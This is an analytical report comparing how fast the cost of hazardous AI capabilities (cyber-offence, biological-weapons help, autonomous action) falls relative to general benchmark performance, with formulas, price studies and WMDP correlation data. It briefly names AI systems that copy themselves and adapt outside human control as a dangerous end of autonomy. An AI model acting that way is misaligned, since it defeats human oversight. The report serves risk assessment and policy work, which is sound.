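# Whether hazardous AI capabilities become cheaper at the same rate as general benchmark performance

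## What is being compared, and how a falling cost is measured

The fixed-performance cost of an AI capability is the lowest price, at a given date, of reaching a chosen score on a test or finishing a chosen task. On general benchmarks, which are standard tests of broad abilities such as science, mathematics or coding, that cost has been falling by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year. Hazardous capabilities are those that could contribute to severe harm. No known study has tracked their cost by a single method, so it is unclear whether they get cheaper at the general rate, faster or more slowly. The answer may also differ between hazards.

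The rate at which a capability's compute requirement falls matters most for laws that classify models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the two main cases. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold for notifying the government at 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A threshold written into law stays fixed while the compute needed for a given capability falls, so the faster it falls, the sooner developers can train a model with that capability without reaching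 the threshold.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN called this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters.

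Three hazards come up throughout this report. Cyber-offence means finding and exploiting weaknesses in software and networks. Help with biological weapons can come from two kinds of system: language models that explain methods and troubleshoot laboratory work, and biological-sequence models, which learn from DNA, RNA or protein data and predict or design sequences. Autonomous action means pursuing a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) places AI systems that copy themselves and adapt outside human control at the dangerous end of autonomous action. The line between hazardous and general abilities is blurry, since a model that debugs code well has much of what it needs to attack code.

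### Training, running and carrying out an attack

"Cheaper" can refer to the cost of training a model, running one, or carrying out an entire harmful act, and these costs change at different rates.

Training compute is measured in operations. According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) relates this count to money with two functions. The first gives the number of operations a sum of money buys, which depends on hardware, and the second gives the performance those operations produce, which depends on algorithms. In the paper's example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8x a year. Over roughly that period, the price-performance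 of AI chips doubled every two years (1.4x a year) and the compute needed to reach that accuracy halved every nine months (2.5x a year). Multiplied together, these give about 3.6x a year, so better hardware and algorithms account for nearly all of the drop.

Only the algorithmic part of the fall in cost weakens a threshold set in FLOP, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute than the threshold. Cheaper chips let more developers afford 10^26 operations, but a model trained with that much compute still meets the threshold.

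"Performance" is hard to define. Pilz and colleagues use the word for directly measurable quantities such as loss, a model's error in predicting text, and use "capability" for the problems a model can solve in the world. The two may improve at different rates. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. A factor calculated from loss alone would therefore miss gains that are directly relevant to hacking and agents.

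The inference price is what it costs to run an existing model. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) track the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score over time and find that it falls by a factor of 13 each year. Some of that decline is unrelated to training, because chips improve and, Roodman and Bye suggest, companies charge a premium for a new level of performance until competition removes it. The inference price is the relevant one for someone who rents a model or downloads an open-weight one (a model whose parameters anyone can take and modify), because someone else has paid for the training.

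Besides AI, the cost of a harmful act includes people, equipment, materials, access to the target, failed attempts and the effort of not getting caught. If AI makes up a tenth of the total, and spending on it falls 13x while nothing else changes, the whole act becomes only 9% cheaper. The saving is much larger where AI replaces a scarce expert, because the expert's wage is saved too. A price series for benchmark questions is a poor guide to this total, and tests of hazardous capabilities usually leave most of it out.

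### Decline factors and the time to a threshold

Call the annual decline factor f: the number by which a cost is divided in one year. The cost then halves every

12 × ln 2 / ln f months.

At 5x a year that is about 5.2 months, and at 13x about 3.2 months.

For a threshold the useful quantity is the time until a capability drops beneath it. Suppose a capability takes C FLOP to train today and the legal line stands at T, somewhere below C. After t years it takes C / f^t, and setting this equal to T gives

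t = ln(C/T) / ln f.

In this formula, f has to be the factor for training compute. Using the 13x price factor instead is an easy mistake, and it makes the threshold look shorter-lived than the evidence on training supports.

The size of the training factor is disputed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated it at about 3x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts many models and tests on one scale of ability, estimates about 6x. A blog post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, proposes a far higher figure for how quickly developers match an existing level of ability with less compute, but this figure has been criticized as an overestimate for several reasons.

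| Training factor per year | Halving time | Years until a capability at 10 times the threshold falls below it | Years from 100 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7.6 months | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6x | 4.6 months | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 60x | 2.0 months | 0.6 | 1.1 |

A capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would therefore fall below a 10^26 FLOP threshold in a little over two years on the older estimate, and in well under a year on the highest. The formula assumes that f stays constant. It also assumes that the same f applies to the hazardous capability, which is the assumption this report examines.

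### Time horizons, and why a longer one is not a lower cost

Much of the evidence on cyber-offence and autonomy does not come as prices at all. It comes as time horizons. Kwa and colleagues, at the research organisation METR, define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. They timed skilled professionals on software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a logistic curve in which the chance of success depends on

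β × (log h − log t),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success drops as tasks lengthen. When t equals h the chance is one half. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds by this measure; o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. A stricter success rate gives a shorter horizon: at 80% the figures were four to six times lower, though they doubled at nearly the same pace.

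A rising horizon does not necessarily mean a falling cost, because METR's headline figures show the best a model can do, whatever the expense. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart of horizon against spending to estimate what models cost per hour of human work replaced. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its most economical point and $13 where its performance began to level off. OpenAI's o3, pushed to its full horizon of an hour and a half, cost $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. These hourly rates are probably too high, because they divide the largest budget a task may use by the horizon, and some of that budget goes on tasks longer than the horizon. Ord also warns that the OpenAI prices in the chart may be wrong. The general point does not depend on these figures, though. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of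 running frontier models, the most capable of their time, rose 3x to 18x a year, over a period in which the price of any fixed level of performance was falling.

A horizon trend is evidence about cost only if the testers keep the budget fixed. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits every model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Under that limit, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

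Turning this into a cost takes one more fact, namely how much horizon an extra token buys. Assume that the horizon H grows as the token budget B raised to some power a, and that it doubles every d months at a fixed budget:

H = k × B^a × 2^(t/d),

with t now in months since the start and k a constant. Hold H fixed and solve for B, and the budget turns out to halve every a × d months. With d = 4.7 and a = 1, so that twice the tokens buy twice the horizon, the budget for a fixed task halves every 4.7 months, or 5.9x a year. With a = 0.5 it halves every 2.35 months, which is 34x a year. The direction may look odd at first. If extra tokens buy little, an older model would have needed an enormous budget to match its successor, so each doubling of the horizon represents a larger saving.

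Results from the firm Lyptus Research, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, give a rough value for a. Raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which implies an a of about 0.76. Combined with Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, that gives a decline of about 7x a year. But two points from one model are weak evidence for an exponent, and the value would be too high if the larger budget went only to tasks that the model had already failed.

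These figures are illustrative, and the power law behind them holds over only part of the range. The slope of Ord's curves falls from 1 at the economical point to 0.1 by the start of the plateau. With a = 0.1, the formula gives a budget that shrinks nearly 50-million-fold a year, which is absurd as a price trend and means that the older model could not do the task at any sensible budget. AISI adds that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets, so a also differs between models. The horizon scale is uneven too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

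The conversion also treats the price of a token as constant. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* describes a case where the price rose. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, took about 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The number of tokens fell more than eightfold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each token cost more.

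### Access and performance

A model of diffusion from Pilz and colleagues links the falling cost to the advancing frontier. More efficient training reduces the money needed to reach a given performance, which they call the access effect, and raises the performance a given sum can buy, which they call the performance effect. Fixed-performance cost tracks the access effect, while a frontier time horizon reflects both the performance effect and rising budgets.

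*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* (Heim and Pilz) describes how an unnamed "Capability X" spreads across three kinds of developer. The largest investor reaches it first. A mid-sized company reaches it later, when the largest investor already has something stronger, and eventually an individual can afford it. A compute threshold that covers the largest investor's models therefore continues to cover new capabilities when they first appear, but older ones become achievable below the threshold one at a time. The paper calls the interval between a capability's discovery and its wide reproduction a critical period, in which governments and companies can prepare defences. If the cost of one hazardous capability fell faster, its critical period would be shorter.

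The basic model assumes that everyone spends a constant amount, shares the same efficiency gains and can use only what they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax each assumption. Frontier companies increasingly keep their algorithmic advances secret, which slows everyone behind them. Publishing a model's parameters speeds others up, because they get the capability without paying to train it.

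### Why hazards might follow the general rate, or depart from it

The argument for a single rate is that hazardous and general tasks require mostly the same skills. An attacker and an ordinary programmer both need to plan, write code, use tools and recover from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that different models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, as one would expect if a common ability explained most of the results. Nearly all their tasks involved software or reasoning, though, so the finding supports a shared rate more strongly for cyber-offence and autonomy than for biology.

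Specialised training is the main reason to expect the cost of hazardous capabilities to fall faster than that of general benchmark performance. Pilz and colleagues note that smaller language models that score well below GPT-4 on general tests have outperformed it in niches such as finance and coding. They also cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structure and took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. They suggest that a model of how viral proteins interact with a host might also need little compute and still help a weapons programme.

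These examples show that a narrow model can need little compute at a given date, but they don't show that its compute needs fall at a faster annual rate. If compute needs fall 6x a year, a one-off tenfold saving brings a threshold crossing forward by 1.3 years and leaves the later rate of decline unchanged. The rate would be higher only if specialised methods kept improving on top of the general gains. The one-off saving may still be enough to cause problems for regulators, since it can put a capability below the threshold as soon as someone first builds it.

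Scarce data could delay a hazardous capability. According to Pilz and colleagues, performance in many specialised fields depends largely on good data, whereas a lack of it did not yet limit general-purpose models when they wrote. If a capability requires laboratory measurements that developers lack, using compute more efficiently does not supply them.

Long chains of steps are less certain to slow the fall in cost. Ord's essay *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) is about how success rates fall as tasks get longer. If every step of an attack has to work and each succeeds 95% of the time, a chain of 32 steps succeeds about 19% of the time. For the chain to succeed half the time, each step needs to succeed about 98% of the time. A long attack therefore costs more than a short one at any date, but its length slows the decline in cost only if reliability improves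 more slowly than skill at single steps. A small gain in reliability can also make a long chain go rather suddenly from rarely succeeding to often succeeding.

The need for physical work is the strongest reason to expect hazardous capabilities to become cheaper more slowly than general benchmark performance, and it applies mainly to biology. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that by 2030 physical work in scientific research will probably have advanced proportionally less than digital work. Someone who gets a laboratory protocol from a language model at a thirteenth of last year's price still has to obtain the materials, grow the cultures and work out why any of them fail.

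## How fast fixed scores on general benchmarks become cheaper

Roodman and Bye's figure of 13x a year is an average over rates that differ widely. They tracked the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, over about three years. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), the method prices completed tasks across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Pricing completed tasks matters because a newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full version of the study, puts the average fall since 2023 at 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the price after a year (0.53^4), a thirteenfold fall.

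The price of a fixed score on game puzzles fell by 39–43% a quarter, or 7x to 10x a year. In mathematics it fell faster, by 50–52% a quarter, or 16x to 19x a year. Prices fell unevenly, however. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on the FrontierMath test changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. A study of that test ending in the spring would have found a much lower rate than one ending in the autumn. The measured rate for any hazard that evaluators test only two or three times could depend on timing in the same way.

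### Price falls slow down as a level ages

The rate at which prices fall differs most between new and old levels of performance. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given score falls by 66% a quarter (75x a year) when a model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter (4.7x a year) two years later. One possible reason is that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance. Another is that the first model to reach a score is often large and reasons at great length, which leaves a lot of room to reduce the compute used.

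If the logarithm of the annual factor declines linearly from ln 75 to ln 4.7 over the two years, the price falls about 38-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second, or roughly 350-fold altogether. A constant 13-fold annual fall would give 169-fold. The linear decline is an assumption, but any smooth path between the 75x and 4.7x rates puts most of the fall in the first year.

Roodman and Bye's best-known example involves a score that models had only recently reached. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, cost about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. They report a 725-fold drop, which works out to about 80x a year. That is six times their average rate and close to their rate for newly reached scores.

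Roodman and Bye name OpenAI's o3 as the model that set the starting price and date its release to 31 January 2025, but Epoch AI elsewhere dates o3 to 16 April. They probably mean the smaller o3-mini, which OpenAI released on 31 January. If the starting point were o3 in April, the same drop would have taken two and a half months less, and the rate would be about 160x a year. Either way, the example shows how fast a new level of performance can become cheap, but it is weak evidence of the general rate.

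*The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT, found a similar pattern in a separate set of prices. They grouped models by GPQA Diamond score and tracked the cheapest ones in each group. The price fell 31x a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7x a year in the lowest. Models reached the high scores more recently, so this comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of newness. Roodman and Bye's result is more informative here because it covers the same score level at different ages.

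### How much of the fall comes from better algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues' overall estimate is 5x to 10x a year, lower than Epoch's. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, took the cheapest provider of each model, and multiplied its prices by the tokens the model had used on a benchmark. Then they dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. On the rest they fitted

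log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time,

where logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price at a constant score. With time in years and natural logarithms, the annual decline factor is e^(−β₂).

They also tried to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Anyone with the hardware can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. A fall in that price should therefore mostly reflect technical change. They divided this fall by the fall in hardware prices, which they put at 30% a year, and attributed the rest to algorithms. The table gives their estimates for GPQA Diamond and for a set of mock papers from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The last row is the ratio of the first two.

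| Annual decline factor | GPQA Diamond (science) | Mock AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value models, all kinds | 5.3x | 11.7x |
| Best-value models, open-weight only | 4.6x | 4.7x |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| Open-weight fall after removing hardware | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| All kinds divided by open-weight | 1.2x | 2.5x |

Overall, fixed scores became cheaper about twice as fast in mathematics as in science, but the algorithmic part is almost the same in both, at a little over 3x. The last row accounts for nearly all of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues interpret the difference between closed and open-weight models as the effect of competition on margins. It could also include technical advances that closed developers kept to themselves, in which case 3x would underestimate algorithmic progress at the best developers. The estimates are also very uncertain, with 90% intervals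 for all kinds of model running from 2.4x to 11.5x for science and from 5.3x to 25.9x for mathematics.

The hardware figure is better supported. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Dividing Epoch's 13x by that leaves almost 9x for algorithms and margins together.

### Coding, where the estimates are furthest apart

Coding is the general skill closest to cyber-offence, and its rate is the least certain. For SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, *The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of a fixed score falls 4.7x a year, based on only 13 data points. The interval runs from 0.7x, which would mean the price rose, to 32x.

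Costs appear to have fallen much faster on two other coding tests. WeirdML has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, in which a model writes code and revises it over five rounds of feedback. Matching GPT-4's score from June 2023 cost about 60 cents a task with GPT-4 itself and 0.14 cents with the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Across all score levels, the cost halved about every two months up to August 2025, a fall of roughly 65x a year. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give 33x and nearly 150x a year. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, the same methods give anything from 31x to over 3,000x a year, because there is little more than a year of results, too little for a precise estimate.

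These rates start from the month in which a model first reached each score, so they give more weight to scores that had only recently been reached. For example, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell about 57x a year up to the release of Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024. No model cheaper than Llama 3.3 70B had matched that score by August 2025, and the rate measured to that date is about 16x a year. The WeirdML series also applies mid-2025 prices to earlier dates, which may place some price cuts on open-weight models too early.

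The rate of decline also varies between tests within mathematics. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) measures the expected cost of getting one correct answer, including the cost of failed attempts. *The Price of Progress* reports that, in those results, the cost fell 24.5x a year on the mathematics test MATH 500 but only 3.2x a year on the harder AIME 2024. The difference between these two tests is larger than the difference between the averages for mathematics and games.

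### Why published rates run from under 2x to 900x

Some of the most quoted figures come from an earlier study by Epoch AI, which found that the price per token fell by between 9x and 900x a year depending on the milestone, and by 40x for GPT-4's level on PhD-level science questions. Reasoning models write many more tokens per question than their predecessors did, so a fall in the token price overstates the fall in the cost of an answer. *The Price of Progress* gives this as one reason its estimate is lower, along with covering a later period and many more models per benchmark.

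At the other extreme, Zhu finds that the quality-adjusted price of a token fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, a decline factor of 1.7x. Zhu built a hedonic index, which relates the prices of all models on sale to their estimated capability to measure how the price of constant capability has changed. Statistics offices need this kind of measure to track inflation. Expensive models stay on sale, and therefore in the index, after a cheaper rival has matched them.

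Someone looking for a hazardous capability needs only one cheap model, so the lowest price is the better measure. Zhu also reports no established fall in the price of a completed task, but states that this series cannot test Epoch's result. The series covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, and it applies token counts from the summer of 2026 to earlier months. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* also uses cost-per-task data from the firm Artificial Analysis, but it follows the price of each capability level and finds that this price falls about 30x a year.

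One of Zhu's findings does apply here. Half of the index's total change came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models entered the market, and the index did not fall at all from January to July 2026. Prices of existing models hardly change. A capability gets cheaper in jumps, when someone releases a new model, and an annual factor averages out those jumps.

### Models tuned to benchmarks, and subsidised prices

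Developers may train small models on material similar to the benchmark questions, or on the questions themselves. A cheap model could then match an expensive one's score without matching its ability, and the price of reaching that score would fall faster than the price of the ability.

Zhu offers the best evidence on how large this effect might be. Zhu's capability scale depends on ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. If a benchmark behaves differently for older and newer models of similar ability, its questions may have leaked. Zhu could check nine of the ten for this sign, and six showed it. Dropping those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.998), but under two of the three statistical methods it roughly halved the part of the price fall that came from rising capability. Under the third, the change was smaller and could have been zero.

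If Epoch's 13x were inflated to the same degree, the true figure would be about 3.6x, because halving a logarithmic rate of decline means taking the square root of the annual factor. That is a pessimistic guess, since Zhu's data don't show that the correction applies to Epoch's benchmarks. WeirdML is some evidence that it doesn't, because few developers had a reason to train for such an obscure test, and its costs still fell at least as fast as Epoch's average.

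When comparing general benchmarks with hazards, the direction of the error matters more than its size. If evaluators keep a cyber test private while the general benchmark is public, tuning inflates only the benchmark's rate. The hazardous capability then appears to get cheaper more slowly than general performance, even if the underlying skills are getting cheaper at the same rate.

Subsidies are a weaker objection. A reader of Roodman and Bye pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, which may explain part of the fall in prices. Subsidies speed up the fall only if they grow as a share of cost, because a constant share lowers the first and last prices in the same proportion. If companies had charged full cost three years ago and half of it today, the subsidy would account for 2^(1/3), or about 1.26x a year, and the annual rate would drop from 13x to 10x. The rate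 would drop to 6x only if they now charged about a tenth of cost.

The available evidence does not suggest subsidies on that scale. Open-weight models became 4.6x to 4.7x cheaper a year, even though the companies hosting them have less reason to sell below cost. DeepSeek, one of the cheapest providers of its own models, reported in early 2025 that its theoretical revenue, assuming no discounts, was more than six times its running costs. Malicious users also benefit from any subsidy. Prices could rise if investors stopped accepting losses, but this would not affect people who have already downloaded a model and run it on their own hardware.

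### The compute needed for training

None of these prices shows how fast a capability drops below a training-compute threshold. Ho and colleagues' estimate that the training compute needed for a given ability falls 6x a year is more relevant. Their scale of ability makes no assumption about how ability depends on training compute, so the fall isn't built into the scale. The older estimate of 3x covers 2012 to 2023 and only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out most of the later training that produced reasoning models.

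The price of reaching a given score can fall without a fall in training compute, because developers can train a smaller model on more data. A common approximation puts training compute at 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and running the model at about 2 × N operations per token. By this approximation, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations to train, and a later one with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10^23. If they score the same and write answers of the same length, the later model is almost nine times cheaper to run. It took slightly more compute to train, however, so the lower price does not bring the capability any closer to falling below a training-compute threshold.

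A reasoning model can reach a given score with less training by reasoning for longer, which makes each answer cost more. The training compute needed for that score would then fall while the price per answer stayed flat or rose.

Epoch finds that the price of new performance levels falls 75x a year. At that rate, a capability that needs ten times the threshold would seem to drop below it in about six months. At 6x a year, it would take about 15 months.

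### Catching up with an existing level

Both training estimates may be too low for developers who are following someone else. Once a strong model exists, others can train a smaller one on its outputs, which is called distillation. They also know that its level of performance can be reached, and often roughly how. The estimate of 60x a year is meant to include these advantages. It comes from taking various levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks, finding the model that had reached each level with the least training compute by each date, and fitting a line through those models for each level. For models from 2023 to 2025, the weighted average of the slopes is about 60x a year and the median is 16x.

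The first objection was that a few models drove the result because they used so much compute for what they could do that almost any successor looks efficient beside them. Rerunning the analysis without two such models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, lowered the average to 44x and left the median at 16x. The critic who raised the objection accepted that it was wrong as stated.

The estimates have other problems. The slopes for individual levels range from 2x to about 30,000x a year, and some rest on only two models. Later models may be more closely tuned to benchmarks. They are also more likely to reason at length, which shifts some of the compute from training to running the model. A distilled model's training total leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it was distilled from.

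The author and the critic ended up with fairly similar forecasts. The author forecast a 20x fall in required compute over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp needed about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, and the critic predicted that within a year some model would match it with around 3 × 10^23, a fall of nearly 13x. The critic still thought that benchmark scores exaggerate real catch-up, but agreed that 3x was too low.

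The distinction between following and leading matters for regulators. If distillation explains most of the fast rate, a capability can spread quickly to models below a threshold only after someone has built it in a larger model, which the threshold may well have covered. Governments would then have some warning, though perhaps less than a year.

### Comparing a hazard with a score of the same age

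The rate at which fixed benchmark scores become cheaper therefore varies with the domain and with how recently models first reached the score. Comparing it with the rate for a hazardous capability is fair only if models first reached the benchmark score and the hazardous capability at about the same time.

If a model first completes a certain simulated network attack in January 2026, and a year later the cheapest successful attempt costs one thirty-eighth as much, this hazard would be following the general trend exactly. On the straight-line assumption, Epoch's rates imply a 38-fold fall for any score in its first year. Comparing the attack with the 13x average would instead make cyber-offence seem to be getting cheaper three times as fast as everything else. An easier attack that models could already carry out in early 2023, and that became 5x cheaper during 2026, would also be close to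 the general rate for a level that old, although it would look slow next to the 13x average.

Evaluators tend to concentrate on dangerous tasks that the newest models have just managed for the first time, so the error will usually make hazardous capabilities appear to become cheaper faster than they do. We cannot yet make a similar correction for training compute, because the catch-up slopes show no clear pattern with age.

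## Whether hazard scores follow general ability: correlation studies

If a single general ability determined how well a model does at everything, hazardous capabilities would become cheaper at the same rate as general performance. This assumes that a model's score on a hazard test depends only on its general ability and rises with it, and that the relation is the same for cheap and expensive models. Suppose that models with a general score of 150 get 60% on some hazard test. Under these assumptions, the cheapest model to reach 150 is always the cheapest to reach 60%, so the two costs are identical at every date. Models also first reach both levels at the same time, which removes the problem of comparing a new hazard with an old benchmark score.

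The premise about cheap models is easier to doubt, because developers often distil them from larger models and some abilities may survive distillation worse than others. A small model has less room for rare facts and may be slightly less reliable at each step, which matters most on long tasks. It could therefore match an older, expensive model on general benchmarks and still do worse on a hazard test.

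A made-up example shows how this would affect costs. Suppose the price of reaching any given general score falls tenfold each year, and at any date, paying ten times as much buys 10 more points. The first model to score 150 costs $10 a task and gets 60% on the hazard test. If later, cheaper models have a shortfall of 5 general-score points, they need a general score of 155 to get the same 60%.

| Cheapest cost per task | At the start | After one year | After two years |
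|---|---|---|---|
| General score of 150 | $10 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Hazard score of 60%, no shortfall | $10 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Hazard score of 60%, shortfall stays at 5 points | $10 | $3.20 | $0.32 |
| Hazard score of 60%, shortfall grows from 5 to 10 points | $10 | $3.20 | $1.00 |

A constant shortfall delays the fall in cost once, and from the second year the hazard gets cheaper at the general rate again. A shortfall that grows as models get cheaper lowers the rate itself, here from 10x to 3.2x a year. More generally, let f be the general annual factor, w the points that a tenfold higher price buys, and q the points of shortfall that each tenfold price cut adds. If the hazard's price falls by x factors of ten in a year, the shortfall grows by qx points, and making that up costs qx/w factors of ten. So x = log₁₀ f − qx/w, and the hazard's annual factor is

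f^(w / (w + q)).

In the example, w and q are both 10, which gives the square root of 10. If cheap models were better at the hazardous task than expected from their general scores, q would be negative and the hazardous capability would get cheaper faster than benchmark performance.

Scatter unrelated to price matters less. Someone looking for a hazardous capability can choose whichever cheap model is unusually good at it, which lowers the cost, but the rate at which the cost falls changes only if the scatter grows or shrinks over time.

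### WMDP and the first correlations

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of hazardous knowledge, let researchers check the first premise across many models. A consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and companies developed the test, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). It has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that the questions themselves are generally benign, so models rarely refuse them and the score reflects a model's knowledge rather than how well its safeguards work.

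Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether common safety tests measure anything besides general ability. They compiled the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differed most. This sum is a model's general ability score, and it captured 70.8% of the variance in the rescaled scores. They then ranked the models by general ability and by WMDP score and calculated how closely the rankings agreed (Spearman's correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement).

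| WMDP subject | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

The paper prints these figures as negative numbers because it reverses WMDP scores so that a higher value means a safer model. The correlations are strong. GPQA, the science test used for many of the price series above, correlated with the same general score at only 0.777. So in 2024, hazardous knowledge followed general ability about as closely as general science did.

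Part of this agreement comes from the wide range of models. The weakest model Ren and colleagues list has half a billion parameters and a general score of −7.56, while the strongest, Mixtral 8x22B, scores 4.85. Almost any two tests would rank such models similarly. If we treat 0.875 as an ordinary linear correlation and keep the scatter around the trend the same, the correlation would be about 0.52 among models whose general scores varied a third as much.

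Biology scores correlated slightly more strongly with training compute than with general ability. This is weak evidence that hazardous knowledge depends on compute as well as general ability. If it does, a model that reached a given general score with less compute would know less about the hazard than one that used more. But the difference is small, the compute figures cover only 21 of the 26 models, and a reading-comprehension test showed the same pattern.

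Ren and colleagues calculate these coefficients across models of all sizes, but their list includes pairs that could test the premise about cheap models directly. Llama-3 8B, for example, had a slightly higher general score than Falcon 40B with a fifth of the parameters. Similar WMDP scores within such pairs would be much better evidence for equal rates than the overall correlation.

### The relation since 2024

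Comparing newer models with older ones takes a general score that spans several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one, and Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks with the method of Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. In its basic form, the index predicts that model m will get the following score on benchmark b:

1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the model's ability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b how sharply scores rise with ability. Fitting all the results together puts models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the record in November 2026 at 174, held by Claude Fable 5.2.

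Comparing these scores with developers' published WMDP results gives a rough picture of what happened to the relation. The WMDP figures below come from Amazon's Nova Premier evaluation, Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Release | ECI | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | December 2024 | 123.9 | 82% | 63% |
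| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 140.7 | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | not given | 77.5% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | not given | 77% |

Chemistry scores rose up to Llama 4 Maverick and then mostly levelled off. Kimi K3 scores 24 points higher than Maverick on the general scale, equivalent to over a year and a half of progress at the frontier, but does no better on the chemistry questions. The developers may have run the test differently, which could explain a few points but probably not the lack of improvement across so large a gap in general ability. So the correlation that Ren and colleagues found among much weaker models does not hold for current ones.

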